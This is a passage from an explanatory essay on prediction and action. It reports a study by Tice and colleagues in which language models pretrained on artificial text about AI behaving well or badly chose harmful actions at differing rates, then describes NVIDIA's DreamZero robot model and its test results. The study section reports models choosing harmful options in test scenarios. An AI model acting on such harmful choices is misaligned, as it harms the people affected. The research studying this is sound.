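The design rules out several other explanations. The third and fourth models received similar amounts of artificial text about AI, so the difference between them must come from what that text described. Tice and colleagues averaged the results over eight versions of each question, which listed the two actions in both orders. The held-back questions make it unlikely that the fourth model had only memorised suitable answers.

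The evidence is much stronger for good descriptions than for bad ones. A model with no preference between the two options would choose the harmful one half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent and the third model's 51 per cent are both close to chance. Adding stories of harmful behaviour also made no difference on the held-back questions. The second model's 31 per cent suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but the filter removed about 9 per cent of the original text, which may have changed more than the model's expectations about AI.

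Part of the effect lasted through post-training, which was the same for all four models. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time and the fourth model 9 per cent. The third model ended up better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple self-fulfilling account. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

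The researchers trained each model only once. They tested choices between two written options, which is very different from testing action. Post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that large developers now use. The added documents also slightly lowered the post-trained models' scores on tests of general ability, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

The experiment covers half of the loop in performative prediction, in which a description leads to the behaviour it describes. In the other half, people would write about that behaviour and developers would train later models on what they wrote. The experiment also gives no evidence that the models try to make descriptions of AI come true, because a model that continued the text in the most likely way, with itself in the role of the AI, would produce the same results. Still, this behaviour is perhaps the closest a language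 model comes to an intention in active inference, because an expectation about what "I" will do determines what the system does.

### Robots that carry out a predicted video

Some recent robots act by predicting in a more literal sense. They generate a short video of the task's next moments and compute the motions that would produce what it shows. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes a two-stage version. A video model first produces images of intermediate goals, and an inverse dynamics model then computes which actions lead from the present view to the predicted one. Other designs generate the video and the actions together. *Action Images* (2026) goes further and represents the actions themselves as images, so the video model needs no separate part for movement.

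Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA built DreamZero, which generates both together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started from a video model with 14 billion parameters, already trained on video from the web. They trained it further on about 500 hours of recordings in which people had steered a two-armed robot through everyday tasks. From the camera images, the positions of the joints and a written instruction, it predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching motions. If $o$ stands for the future images, $a$ for the actions and $h$ for everything the robot knows so far, the model has learned

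$$p(o, a \mid h) = p(o \mid h)\; p(a \mid o, h)$$

The first factor predicts what will happen, and the second is an inverse dynamics model. DreamZero predicts mainly in images, which a reflex can't carry out, so it has to learn to convert its predictions into movement, a step that active inference leaves to the spinal cord. It needed only 30 minutes of recordings from a different two-armed robot to learn to control that one too.

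Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with robot models that map images and instructions directly to actions. Most of the scores measure task progress, so unfinished tasks get partial credit.

| Test, always with new places and objects | DreamZero | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, tasks from training | 62.2% progress | 27.4% progress |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks | 39.5% progress | 16.3% progress |
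| One-armed robot, new tasks | 49% progress | 33% progress |
| One-armed robot, new tasks completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The two-armed robot's new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. Partial credit makes the one-armed robot look more capable than it is, since it completed only 9 of its 40 attempts at new tasks, compared with 5 for the best rival. NVIDIA ran the tests itself, but it has published the model's weights so that others can check the results.

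Predicting someone else's movement, which active inference treats as a hazard, seems to help DreamZero. Ye and colleagues filmed people doing nine of the new tasks from a first-person view, for 12 minutes in total, and trained DreamZero to predict the films while continuing to train it on the robot recordings. The films contained no data on motor actions, yet progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. Using 20 minutes of film of another robot instead raised it to 55.4 per cent. Both gains are uncertain because the standard errors were 8 to 10 points, and the continued training on robot recordings may have contributed to them.

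DreamZero doesn't start imitating whoever it sees in the films, because its predictions aren't turned into movement during this training. When it acts, its cameras show its own grippers, so the predicted video presumably continues with those grippers rather than human hands. The camera view would then serve as the identity label, though Ye and colleagues did not test what happens when a person is working in the same scene.

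The robot also starts from rest without trouble, although nothing weakens the camera and joint-sensor signals showing that it is still. Ye and colleagues had removed idle stretches from the training recordings, so a motionless arm with an instruction was nearly always about to move. The current evidence of stillness therefore does not contradict the prediction of movement, which covers the next 1.6 seconds. Engineers would choose this solution to the first problem of active inference, and it needs no sensory attenuation.

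Ye and colleagues found that robots controlled by DreamZero generally follow its predicted video even when the video is wrong, and that most failures began with such errors. A smaller version with 5 billion parameters produced more false details in its videos, and its progress on simple tasks was 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the full model trained for the same time.

Unfinished video predictions harm a robot's performance less if its model was trained to act on them. When Ye and colleagues cut the number of steps in which DreamZero refines its video and motions from four to one to save time, its progress at clearing a table fell from 83 to 52 per cent. A version trained to compute precise motions from unfinished video reached 74 per cent with a single step.

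DreamZero also limits how far an error can spread. After each stretch of movement, it replaces the predicted images with the real ones, so the next prediction starts from what actually happened. A language model has no such replacement for the words it has already written. But the real images correct only DreamZero's record of the scene. If it misinterprets the instruction and predicts a hand closing on the wrong cup, the camera images will match the prediction as the hand approaches that cup, so they won't correct the mistake.
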